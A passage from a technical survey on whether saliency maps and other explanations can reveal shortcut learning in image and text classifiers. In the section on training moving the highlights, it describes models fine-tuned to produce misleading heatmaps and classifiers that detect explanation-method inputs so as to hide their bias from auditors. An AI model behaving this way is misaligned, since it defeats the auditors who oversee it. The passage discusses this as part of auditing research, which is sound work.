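When the auditor knew about the tag and looked at images containing it, the highlights pointed to it. The table shows how visually similar each heatmap is to an ideal one that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical.

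| Saliency method | Bone age, model relies on the tag | Bone age, clean model | Dog breeds, model relies on the tag | Dog breeds, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The clean models' heatmaps also resembled the tag, although adding the tag hardly ever changed their answers. For dog breeds, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better in the clean model than in the model that relied on it. An auditor who saw a highlighted tag could therefore reject a sound model. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the scrambling test, was the best at pointing to a known tag but also among the most prone to false alarms.

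The highlights did worse with the blurred background, even when the auditor knew to look for it. A heatmap can show that the background mattered, but a person may not realize that the blur is the reason. TCAV also detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them. It gave fewer false alarms than the highlights, but it missed the blur too.

If the auditor didn't know about the artefact, none of the three kinds of explanation gave a clear warning. TCAV tests only the concepts someone thinks of, and its scores for concepts other than the artefact looked much the same in clean and reliant models. The training images helped only if the auditor happened to start from a test image with the artefact. For highlights, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of reliant and clean models on images without the artefact. The bone-age heatmaps differed, with a similarity of only 0.35 to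 0.39 for every saliency method except Guided Backpropagation. But separately trained clean models may also produce different heatmaps, so an auditor could not conclude from a difference alone that something was wrong.

They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some received a warning about possible artefacts and others did not. These are the median answers:

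| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad highlights | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received the warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the reliant model. People who saw SmoothGrad highlights without a warning gave it a 3, compared with a 4 from those who saw no explanation, so the highlights seem to have made them less confident in it.

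These results help explain why the husky experiment went so well, since many of the students already suspected the snow. Highlights can still reveal an unexpected flaw, as Grad-CAM did with the classifier for doctors and nurses. A systematic audit also has an advantage over looking at a few clean images, because sorting by low SC should bring any images with the tag to the top of the list. The auditor would then have a suspicion to test by adding the tag to other images, as Adebayo and colleagues did to check their own models.

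### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than the 2022 study suggested. They first criticised the similarity measure, using a simulation to compare ideal heatmaps, which marked exactly what the model used, with pure noise. In the test with a known artefact, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965, so a high score did not show that a heatmap was any good.

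This criticism also weakens the evidence for false alarms, which uses the same measure. However, Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity close to zero between two images of random noise. The measure evidently depends heavily on how the images are prepared, so the values in the first table above are safer for comparing models than for judging how good any one heatmap is.

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the measure with a classifier that receives a heatmap and predicts whether it came from a reliant or a clean model. For each artefact, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean models to recognise simple shapes from two public collections, dSprites and 3dshapes. They produced the heatmaps with Integrated Gradients, then trained the classifier on heatmaps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30 of each. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

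| Artefact | Accuracy on dSprites | Accuracy on 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Small square in the corner | 79.9% | 100% |
| Vertical stripe | 83.1% | 99.6% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% | 98.7% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on images that did not contain the artefact and did not belong to the label associated with it. People could see nothing suspicious in the heatmaps for those images.

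The experiment supports the claim that highlights can contain information about a shortcut, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to find an unknown one. The classifier learned from 70 models known to rely on a particular artefact, and anyone who can build those models already knows what the artefact is. The classifier may also have used a general difference between the two groups of heatmaps, such as how scattered they were, which wouldn't show where the evidence lay. Overlap scores measure only location, so they could miss this information, as people did.

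### Tests where the true features are known

Planting an artefact shows that a model uses it, but the model may use other features as well. Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tried to control this more tightly. They changed some labels so that the original features could predict them only up to a certain accuracy, then added a feature that predicted the new labels. A model that exceeds that accuracy must be using the added feature. Adebayo and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues also found highlights ineffective for artefacts people can't see.

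A model could still rely on only part of an added feature. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates a similar problem with a network trained on images whose labels depended on objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A saliency method that correctly ignored the centre would have scored lower for leaving out evidence relevant to the label.

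They therefore set the weights of a network by hand. Its task is to name the most common colour among several patches on a plain background. To detect a target colour, it computes

$$C = \max(0,\; I_R + I_G + I_B - 2),$$

where each $I$ is 1 if the pixel's red, green or blue value matches the target and 0 otherwise. $C$ is 1 only if all three match. The network then counts the matching pixels for each colour and picks the largest count. Every pixel in the patches therefore matters equally, and nobody has to guess what the network used.

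A saliency method passed if its F1 score against the true features was at least 0.5. Several passed only under certain settings:

- Integrated Gradients passed when its baseline was the true background, a very dark grey, and failed when it was black. With the true background as the baseline, background pixels get no importance, because they don't differ from it.
- LIME passed or failed depending on the program that divided the image into patches.
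- Grad-CAM passed as a guide to the pixels that supported the answer, but its coarse map also covered some of their surroundings.
- DeepSHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution relative to a set of baselines, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that counted for the answer with those that counted against it.

Black is a common default baseline, and an auditor of a trained model can't look up the right one. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a method that passes on this network may fail on another. They did not test transformers.

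The heatmaps disagreed with each other even on this simple network. Trusting the regions where several saliency methods agree can also mislead, because some methods are nearly the same calculation. Adebayo and colleagues note that, for networks with a common activation function and no constant terms, versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT give the same result as multiplying the input by its gradient. Agreement between those three would therefore be only one piece of evidence. Agreement between gradients and a method that alters the image and runs the model again would be stronger evidence.

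### Deleting what the method highlighted

Deletion tests, such as comprehensiveness in the ERASER benchmark, directly check faithfulness, or whether the highlights show what the model used. For images, they mask the highlighted pixels and measure how far the model's confidence falls.

However, a photograph full of grey holes looks unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by giving their network extra connections that produced erratic results whenever an unfamiliar colour appeared. They ranked saliency methods by a deletion test and by their agreement with the true features. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 without the extra connections and 0.47 with them. For an insertion test, which starts from a blank image and adds the highlighted pixels back, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02, so the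 test was no longer useful for choosing a saliency method.

As a remedy, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) proposes deleting the highlighted pixels from the training images and retraining the model. Because the model has now been trained on images with missing pixels, a large loss of accuracy suggests that the deleted pixels contained useful information. But the retrained model is a different model and may have learned to use evidence that the original ignored.

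Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, apply deletion tests to segmentation models. If $s$ is the model's average confidence in the right label across an object, and $s'$ is its confidence after covering the 20% of the object's pixels with the highest importance, the score is

$$\frac{s - s'}{s} .$$

A fall in confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 would score 0.5. They also cover the most highlighted pixels outside the object and measure how much a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly.

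One study compared a gradient method with a grid method, which covers each square of a grid in turn and records how much the model's confidence falls. The grid method did best on the deletion test, while the gradient method was faster and gave more stable heatmaps. Combining the two beat the gradient method on the deletion test in all 17 runs, but was less faithful than the grid method alone.

The grid method's win is unsurprising, because it builds its heatmap by covering parts of the image, which is also how the test works. Stability isn't evidence of faithfulness either, since an edge detector would also produce much the same outlines if the brightness changed slightly. The insertion test gave a different ranking, which favoured broad heatmaps. Sakib and colleagues describe their results as trends because they did not test for statistical significance. An auditor would do better to choose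 a test that matches the question, such as whether the answer depends on the background, than to look for the saliency method with the best overall score.

### The impossibility theorem

Better engineering may not solve the problem for some popular saliency methods. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on every method with two properties. The first, completeness, means that the importance numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. The second, linearity, means roughly that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's importance must come from its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, have both properties.

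The theorem also assumes that the models can behave very differently near an input without changing their output at that input or at the baseline. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

Suppose someone uses the importance numbers to decide between two claims about the model, for example that raising a feature slightly would raise the output, or that it would not. Let the sensitivity be the chance of recognising the first claim when it is true, and the specificity the chance of recognising the second. In the worst case over the possible models,

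$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1 .$$

A coin toss achieves 1, so the importance numbers may be no better than guessing.

A model with one feature shows why. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1, and three models that all output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input:

- The output of model A rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- The output of model B reaches 1 halfway and then stays flat.
- The output of model C rises to 2 halfway and then falls back to 1.

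Completeness requires the importance to be 1 in all three cases, so the importance alone can't distinguish them. Yet a small increase in the feature would raise the output of A, leave B unchanged and lower the output of C, if each continues in the same direction. A feature can also have zero importance even though a small change in it would change the output. This happens if the output rises from 0 to 1 by the halfway point and then falls back to 0. In an audit, that feature could be a shortcut missing from the highlights.

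The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients or Grad-CAM, which are not complete, though they have problems of their own. It covers the worst case, not how often trained networks behave like B or C. It can also fail to hold for a narrower class of models, such as purely linear ones, which importance numbers describe very well. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that repeatedly changing the feature and rerunning the model can succeed where importance numbers fail. This takes many runs if there are many features, but an auditor with a specific suspicion may need to change only one.

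### When an accurate highlight misleads

Even perfectly faithful highlights can lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion. Haufe and colleagues (2014) showed this with a simple example in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. A model has two features,

$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise},$$

and the label equals the signal. The best linear model is $x_1 - x_2$, which cancels the noise and predicts the label exactly. It needs $x_2$, even though $x_2$ has no relationship with the label. Statisticians call a feature like this a suppressor variable.

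Something similar could happen with photographs of skin. A lesion's brightness depends on its pigment and the lighting, while the brightness of the healthy skin next to it depends mostly on the lighting. A good model might compare the two to interpret the lesion, even though the healthy skin alone would not show whether the lesion is cancerous.

A person asked to mark the relevant evidence would probably mark only the lesion, $x_1$. The gradient of $x_1 - x_2$ is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so both features are equally important and both belong in the highlights. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is 1.0 and SC is 0.5. An audit with a cut-off of 0.7 would classify a correct answer as context dependent. A deletion test would support that result, because replacing $x_2$ with zero puts the noise back into the prediction.

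The auditor might then try to fix the model by removing its access to the context, but this would make its predictions worse. Suppose the signal and the noise are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Without $x_2$, the best linear prediction is $x_1/2$, and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.5.

Wilming and colleagues (2023) worked through many popular saliency methods on a two-feature problem of this kind in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, and found that most gave importance to the suppressor. Haufe and colleagues suggest a different calculation for linear models, which multiplies the weights by the covariances of the features. Here that gives

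$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The suppressor now gets a score of zero, which correctly indicates that it doesn't vary with the label. But this score describes the data and hides the model's dependence on $x_2$.

That dependence matters if, where the model is used, the light on the healthy skin is unrelated to the light on the lesion. The two kinds of noise then no longer cancel, and the mean squared error rises to 2, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting the average. So the auditor has reason to care about $x_2$, even though it isn't a shortcut, because it never predicted the label. The auditor needs to check whether the lighting will stay consistent, which overlap scores don't measure.

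### Training can move the highlights

So far, the models have had no incentive to produce good highlights. That changes if developers train a model to increase its overlap with human marks, or choose between models by their overlap scores. Suppose a classifier relies entirely on one background pixel, $b$, and two neighbouring pixels in the lesion, $p$ and $q$, have the same value in every real photograph. Compare

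$$f = b \qquad \text{and} \qquad g = b + 100(p - q) .$$

The two models give the same output for every real photograph, because $p - q$ is always zero. But in the second model, plain gradients give $p$ and $q$ an importance of 100 each, ignoring signs, and $b$ an importance of only 1. If the highlights are the two most important pixels, they now lie entirely within the lesion and SC is 1.0, even though the model still makes every decision from the background.

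Real networks can behave this way too. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo and colleagues (2019) deliberately fine-tuned image classifiers so that their heatmaps highlighted the wrong places, with little loss of accuracy. A training penalty for poor overlap could also make heatmaps misleading, even if nobody intends it. Gao and colleagues used such a penalty, so this may have happened to their retrained model.

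A deletion test would catch the problem in the example above. Painting the whole lesion one shade of grey leaves $p - q$ at zero and the output unchanged, while changing $b$ changes the output. The test has to change the lesion's pixels together, because changing $p$ alone would make the lesion seem extremely important.

Someone who expects such a test can also prepare for it. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that detected the altered inputs these methods create. The classifiers gave biased answers on real data and harmless ones on the altered inputs, so the explanations hid the bias. An auditor who suspects deliberate manipulation therefore needs to test the model on realistic variations, such as photographs of similar lesions on different backgrounds. If the developers used the overlap score as a training target, the audit should also include at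 least one test they did not train the model to pass.

### Models that explain themselves

Another response is to build the explanation into the model. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, propose PiNets, networks that first produce a map of importance numbers and then calculate the answer directly from it. In their image classifier, the score for a label is

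$$y = a + b^2 \sum_i \pi_i(x)\, x_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $\pi_i(x)$ is its importance in this image, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training. Anyone can add up the contributions and get the model's exact score. They call such an explanation "aligned" because the prediction follows directly from it, which is a different meaning from agreement with human marks.

This ensures that the map is related to the output, but it doesn't guarantee that the map is useful. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to detect triangles in images that could also contain squares and circles. When the component that produces the map was poorly chosen, the networks were still highly accurate but their maps looked random. With a better component, most of the importance fell on the triangles. Averaging ten networks, or training each network to produce the same map when given only the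 parts of the image that the map highlights, brought the maps to about the level of Grad-CAM. That comparison used the best cut-off for each method, chosen using the true outlines, which an auditor would rarely have. Without such tuning, the PiNets generally did better than Grad-CAM.

The best maps came from networks that also learned from 25 outlines of the triangles. Here the model can't change the map without changing the numbers that make up its answer, so the trick with $p$ and $q$ would not work in the same form. But a separate part of the network calculates $\pi_i(x)$ from the entire image and may use evidence that the map doesn't show. Lobet and Chiaromonte give the example of a map that highlights a cat because the network detected a litter box beside it. Every contribution to the score would come from the cat's pixels, GTC and SC could both be perfect, and the model might still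 miss a cat in a room without a litter box. They leave a thorough test of this problem to later work. The most direct check, as with an ordinary network, is to remove the litter box and see whether the answer changes.

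## Is the human annotation the right standard?

Even if the highlights show exactly what a model used, an overlap score depends on what the annotator marked. "Ground truth" can mean where the object is, where a person looked, or which evidence justifies the answer.

Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that annotations often mark the object named by the label, which may not be the evidence people use to identify it. Someone may need only a dog's face to recognize a dog, so an outline of the whole animal includes more than they need. To recognize a black disc as a hockey puck, they may also need to see a player or an ice rink, which an outline of the puck leaves out. If a model's highlights cover only the dog's face, its decision is classed as a sufficient subset when the annotation outlines the whole dog, and as human aligned when the annotation outlines only the face.

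The puck can end up in three categories. Imagine that a model correctly answers "puck" and its highlights cover 20 of the image's 100 cells, including the puck, a stick and some of the ice. The puck itself fills two cells. One viewer glances at it and then looks mostly at the players' faces. Another person marks everything that shows the disc is a puck, including the stick and the lines on the ice. With a cut-off of 0.5 for both measures, the results could be:

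| What the marks record | Marked cells | Shared with the highlights | GTC | SC | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the puck is | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 | Context dependent |
| Where a viewer looked | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Sufficient context |
| What justifies "puck" | 25 | 18 | 0.72 | 0.90 | Human aligned |

The third standard, people's stated reasons, is closest to what "the right reasons" means, but it takes the most work to collect. Object outlines are common because many datasets already have them. Eye-tracking looks like a low-effort alternative to both.

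### Where people look

*WebQAmGaze* (2023), which presents a set of webcam eye-tracking recordings, argues that marking evidence is slow and deliberate, which allows the annotator's biases to affect the result, while gaze comes naturally from reading. But people also look at words for reasons other than relevance. For example, readers in the dataset spent more time on longer words.

Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) used these recordings for *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*. Participants saw a question and then read a paragraph to find the answer. Other people had already marked the answer, which averaged two or three words in a text of 80 to 100. The researchers measured how often participants spent longer on a marked word than on an unmarked one. Chance would give 50%, and the average was about 60% in English and Spanish and 70% in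 German.

Poor webcam tracking explains part of this. A group of volunteers with more accurate tracking reached a median of 77% to 81% on some of the English texts. Gaze also matched the marks less well when the answer came late in the paragraph, probably because people had to read everything before it.

The models' highlights often matched the marked answers better than people's gaze did. With layer-wise relevance propagation, they did so 67% to 96% of the time, counting only questions that the model answered reasonably well. A person who found the right answer could therefore score lower than a model in an audit that compared the person's gaze and the model's highlights with the marked answer.

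Gaze may still be useful for comparing saliency methods. Brandl and colleagues ranked five methods by agreement with gaze and again by agreement with the marked answers. The two rankings were significantly correlated in 9 of 12 combinations of model and language. However, attention from a model's first layer tended to rank higher when compared with gaze than with the marked answers, so the choice of standard can affect which method looks most human. Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam gaze can't yet fully replace marked evidence.

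*REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data* (2021) allows a similar comparison for chest X-rays. It contains radiologists' eye movements while they dictated reports and the ellipses they drew around abnormalities. In *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2022) point out that radiologists scan almost the whole image, so their gaze over a full session covers many healthy areas.

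They therefore kept only the gaze from around the time the radiologist named a finding, starting at most 1.5 seconds before the sentence that mentioned it. This time window matched the ellipses best of those they tried, but the IoU was still only 0.233. Some of the mismatch may come from their processing, since they blurred each gaze point and the program they used to find diagnoses in the reports made mistakes.

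They also trained models to locate abnormalities, using either gaze or ellipses. Gaze helped, but only about as much as 15% of the ellipses would have. The benefit disappeared when they used gaze without matching it to the findings. The test compared the models' output with ellipses, which gave the models trained on ellipses an advantage. Even so, gaze seems to be a poor substitute for drawn regions, because it records where people searched as well as what they found.

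### Do people mark enough evidence?

People who mark evidence are trying to record their reasons, but they may leave something out. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied ERASER's two faithfulness tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, to human marks instead of a model's highlights. Unlike in ERASER, both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

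Human marks often did badly. Even for RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models they tested, the comprehensiveness scores were only about 0.3 to 0.5. Their examples show three ways this can happen:

- **The annotator left out something essential.** To check the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, an annotator marked evidence that didn't include the album's title. The marked words got a sufficiency score of 0.005.
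- **The annotator left out a duplicate.** A comment contained two insults and the annotator marked one. Deleting it changed almost nothing, because the other insult remained.
- **The model was at fault.** One sentence said that a man "sits" on a couch and another that he is "laying down". The marks were good enough for a person to see the contradiction, but the model hadn't learned that the two words conflict.

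A low score doesn't show whether the person or the model made the mistake. One way to find out is to show a second person only the marked words. If that person can reach the answer, the marked words are sufficient and the model failed to use them.

Carton and colleagues also measured accuracy. They compared a RoBERTa model that used the full text with one that was trained on full texts but received only the marked words at test time, and with one that saw only marked words in both training and testing. This is how they rate the human marks in each dataset:

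| Dataset | Task | Average share of text marked | Quality of the marks, judged by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Checking claims against Wikipedia | 24% | Strong |
| MultiRC | Answering questions about a text | 23% | Strong |
| Movie | Judging whether a film review is positive | 11% | Strong |
| E-SNLI | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 25% | Mixed |
| SST | Judging snippets of film reviews | 35% | Poor |
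| WikiAttack | Finding personal attacks in comments | 19% | Poor |

The accuracy test and the sufficiency score can give different results. The human-marked words in MultiRC and SST had almost the same sufficiency, about 0.85, but reducing the text to those words raised accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on SST. In MultiRC, the rest of the text may have led the model to some wrong answers, so removing it could lower the model's confidence in its original answers while improving its accuracy.

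Neither of the poor results is strong evidence against human judgement. For SST, people rated the sentiment of each phrase but did not mark evidence. Carton and colleagues used a program to turn those ratings into marks. For WikiAttack, annotators marked personal attacks, so comments without an attack had almost nothing marked. The mixed result for E-SNLI may have a related cause. Annotators marked nearly 40% of the words when one sentence followed from the other, but 16% when the two were unrelated. A model trained on the marked words could learn to use their number as a clue to how the sentences are related.

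The evidence that a comment is harmless is that the whole comment contains no attack, just as the evidence that an X-ray is healthy is that the whole image shows no disease. If a person marks nothing, $|G| = 0$, so SC is zero wherever the highlights fall and GTC is undefined because it divides zero by zero. An overlap audit therefore can't assess these decisions, even though a hospital would want to know whether a model that correctly predicted "no disease" did so for the right reasons.

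Sufficiency scores can hide this problem. One harmless comment had no marked words but scored 0.971, because the model also answered "no attack" when given no text. Carton and colleagues correct for this as one would correct an overlap score for chance, using the score of an empty set of marks as the baseline. This comment's score equals the baseline, so its corrected score is zero.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) raise another doubt about sufficiency. They found that some models classified texts best when the marked words looked least sufficient. They conclude that the score measures the effect of the surrounding words more than the strength of the marked ones. But part of this pattern follows from the calculation. They measured the fall in the probability of the correct label, which can be large only if the model gave that label a high probability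 to begin with.

### When annotators disagree

Different people may also mark different evidence for the same answer. Suppose three people label the sentence "The soup arrived cold and our waiter was rude" as negative and mark their reasons:

- Ana marks "cold" and "rude".
- Ben marks "soup", "cold", "waiter" and "rude".
- Cleo marks only "cold".

An auditor can combine their marks in several ways. The union contains every word that anyone marked, the majority contains words that at least two people marked, and the intersection contains words that all three marked. If the model's highlights are "cold" and "rude", its answer is correct and the cut-off is 0.7, the choice determines the category:

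| Standard | Marked words | GTC | SC | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | soup, cold, waiter, rude | 0.50 | 1.00 | Sufficient subset |
| Majority | cold, rude | 1.00 | 1.00 | Human aligned |
| Intersection | cold | 1.00 | 0.50 | Context dependent |

Soft marks keep the disagreement by scoring each word by the share of people who marked it. "Cold" gets 1, "rude" gets 0.67, "soup" and "waiter" get 0.33 each, and the other words get 0. The highlights then cover 1.67 of a total weight of 2.33, so the soft version of GTC is 0.71. Soft labels do the same for the answer. If Cleo had called the sentence neutral, its label would be 67% negative and 33% neutral.

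*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines two hate-speech datasets, one of English posts marked by three people each and one of Brazilian Portuguese comments marked by two experts. It reports an average IoU between annotators of 0.35 for one and 0.67 for the other. The paper gives the same dataset name for both figures, but the lower one presumably belongs to the English posts, where other measures also show less agreement. If so, an auditor who required an IoU of 0.5 would typically reject one annotator's marks on an English post when comparing them with another's.

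Annotators sometimes disagree about the evidence because they disagree about the label. Two annotators labeled a post about immigration as hate speech. A third labeled it as offensive instead, and was the only one to mark the word "idiot". Taking the union of their marks would make "idiot" evidence for hate speech, although neither annotator who chose that label marked it. An auditor should therefore check whether annotators agree on the label before combining their marks.

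Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers on different versions of the marks, then compared hard measures such as IoU F1, which need a yes or no for each word, with soft measures such as AUPRC, which use degrees of importance. The table shows one type of classifier, which learns to make its attention match the marks. The soft version, which also used soft labels, is the better of two they report for this classifier.

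| Marks used in training | English, IoU F1 | English, AUPRC | Portuguese, IoU F1 | Portuguese, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.484 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.763 |
| Randomly chosen words | 0.557 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.694 |
| Soft | 0.530 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.814 |

They conclude that both kinds of measure generally favour softer marks. This table supports that only for AUPRC on the English posts. On the Portuguese comments, where the experts agreed more, the majority marks did best on both measures. Randomly chosen words had the highest IoU F1 on the English posts, which suggests small differences in this measure mean little. Each result also comes from a single training run.

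The choice of measure seems to matter. Across about ten versions of the classifiers, the correlation between IoU F1 and AUPRC was 0.01 in English and 0.35 in Portuguese. Developers looking for the model with the most human-like evidence could easily choose a different one depending on the measure.

Kamp and colleagues compared the union with the intersection on the same English posts. The union had better sufficiency for all four models they tested, and models mostly learned better from it. They suggest that words marked by only some annotators still carry useful information, and that a single annotator might mark too little. But the union contains at least as many words as the intersection, and keeping more of a text usually keeps the model's output closer to the original. They don't compare the union with other sets of words of the same size, so its advantage may come partly from size.

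For an audit, the best standard depends on which fault the auditor wants to find. A highlighted word that nobody marked is more suspicious than one that only one person marked, so the union of the annotations is a sensible standard for SC. It is most worrying when a model doesn't use a word that everyone marked, so the intersection suits GTC. In the soup example, both scores would be 1.0. This combination is lenient, but the decisions that fail it deserve attention.

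### Evidence that nobody marked

Annotators can agree on evidence that is unreliable. They may all accept the rink as evidence for a puck, but a model that depends on the rink could fail on a puck in a shop window. Snow behind a husky poses the same problem, though fewer people would accept it as evidence. In both cases, the auditor needs to know whether the context will still predict the answer where the model is used. Photographs of pucks away from the ice would test this directly.

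Conversely, a model can use good evidence that people don't know about. Cancer cells can lie beyond a lesion's edge, and the dermatologist who examined the melanoma classifier wondered whether highlights there reflected "really subtle changes that we are not picking up". An outline of the lesion excludes both any such changes and the artefacts beside benign lesions, so SC can't distinguish new evidence from a shortcut.

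Boggust and colleagues report no test of the dermatologist's idea. There are at least four possible explanations for highlights on the surrounding skin, and each predicts different results:

| Explanation | Does replacing the surrounding skin affect the output? | Does that skin alone predict the diagnosis in the original data? | Does it do so at a new clinic? | Does a pathologist find cancer cells there? |
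|---|---|---|---|---|
| The highlights are too coarse | No | Either | Either | Either |
| The model uses an artefact | Yes | Yes | No | No more than elsewhere |
| The model uses the skin to correct for lighting | Yes | No | No | No more than elsewhere |
| The model detects unseen cancer | Yes | Yes | Yes | More than elsewhere |

For the first test, the auditor could replace the surrounding skin with healthy skin photographed under the same lighting. The edit needs to look natural, as in any deletion test. For the second and third tests, the auditor could train a separate classifier on photographs with the lesion covered, then test it on new images from the same collection and from elsewhere.

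The new clinic must not share the original clinic's shortcuts. If both clinics place a ruler beside lesions that worry the doctor, the ruler will predict cancer in both, and the shortcut will look like a discovery. Adding the ruler to photographs of harmless lesions would show whether the model relies on it. A real discovery could fail the third test if the new clinic's cameras don't capture the subtle changes, so failing that test is not conclusive.

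For the final test, a pathologist should compare tissue from the highlighted skin with tissue from other skin at the same distance from the lesion, without knowing which is which. Asking a dermatologist to look at the highlighted photograph again is not enough, because someone who knows where the model found its evidence may see a pattern that isn't there, and would still miss changes that are invisible to the eye. Surgeons normally remove some surrounding skin along with a melanoma, so samples should often be available. If the highlighted skin contains cancer cells more often, the original outlines were incomplete, and the auditor should redraw them before counting those decisions against the model.

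## Can scores for single decisions be added up to a verdict on the whole model?

A hospital choosing between two melanoma classifiers needs a judgement on each classifier, not on thousands of separate photographs. Boggust and colleagues scored single decisions partly so that analysts could rank, sort and aggregate them across a dataset, and the simplest way to aggregate scores is to average them. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, propose reporting this average next to accuracy, as a measure of how often a model decides for the right reasons. If $A_i$ is the overlap score for decision $i$ and there are $N$ decisions, then

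$$\text{explanation alignment} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i .$$

They calculate it once with IoU and once with the pointing game, which gives 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The pointing game average is the share of hits, while the IoU average is the average amount of overlap, so an explanation alignment of 0.4 with IoU doesn't mean that 40% of the decisions had good evidence.

### Finding a planted shortcut

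Bang and colleagues first tried the average on models with a planted shortcut. They took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black, and added a small coloured square to the top left corner of every image. In one version each digit had its own colour (red for 0, orange for 1 and so on), and in the other the colours were random. They trained a small network on each version, used plain gradients to produce the highlights and treated the digit's pixels as the human marks.

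| | Trained with random colours | Trained with matching colours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when colours match the digits | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy when colours are random | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Highest point on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Highest point on the square | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Mean IoU with the digit | 0.294 | 0.087 |
| Mean IoU with the square | 0.001 | 0.222 |

A developer who had only images with matching colours would see accuracies of 98.1% and 99.6%, and would probably choose the network that fails when the colours change. The pointing game separates the two networks clearly on those same images. The 93.7% for the square is also far above the chance rate of about 3%, since the square fills 25 of the 784 pixels.

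The sound network's scores are lower than one might expect, given that the colours gave it nothing to learn from. Its highest point fell on the digit in only 69.9% of the images. The marks may partly explain this. A black pixel in the gap of a 3 can matter a great deal, because white there would make the digit look more like an 8, but a highest point there counts as a miss because it lies outside the digit. So 69.9% may be close to the best score a sound network can get here, and an auditor with only one network to examine would not know that.

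For a more realistic test, Bang and colleagues trained two classifiers to recognise smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using only people with black or blond hair. They trained one on biased data, in which black-haired people who smiled and blond people who didn't outnumbered the opposite combinations by 100 to 1, and the other on balanced data. The biased test data had the same pattern at 10 to 1. Grad-CAM produced the highlights, and the human marks covered the area around the mouth.

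| | Trained on balanced data | Trained on biased data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the biased test set | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy on a balanced test set | 92.4% | 66.2% |
| Highest point on the mouth | 26.3% | 0.0% |
| Mean IoU with the mouth | 0.175 | 0.005 |

A rule that used only hair colour would be right 90.9% of the time on the biased test set. The biased classifier did only slightly better. It was over 99% accurate on the two common combinations of hair colour and expression, but 15.0% accurate on one rare combination and 47.0% on the other.

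A score of zero on the mouth is a strong reason to look more closely at a smile classifier. But the heatmaps of the classifier trained on balanced data also fell outside the mouth in 73.7% of the photographs. They often covered the cheeks and eyes, which people also use to recognise a smile, so Bang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could mark the whole face instead. That would score the good classifier more fairly, but it would also raise the biased classifier's score, because some of its highlights covered the eyebrows, which lie within the face and show hair colour.

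### Three classifiers with the same accuracy

Bang and colleagues then trained three classifiers on the balanced smile data in the same way, and all three were 92% to 93% accurate. This time they compared the highlights with five separate regions of the head. The table shows how often the highest point fell in each region.

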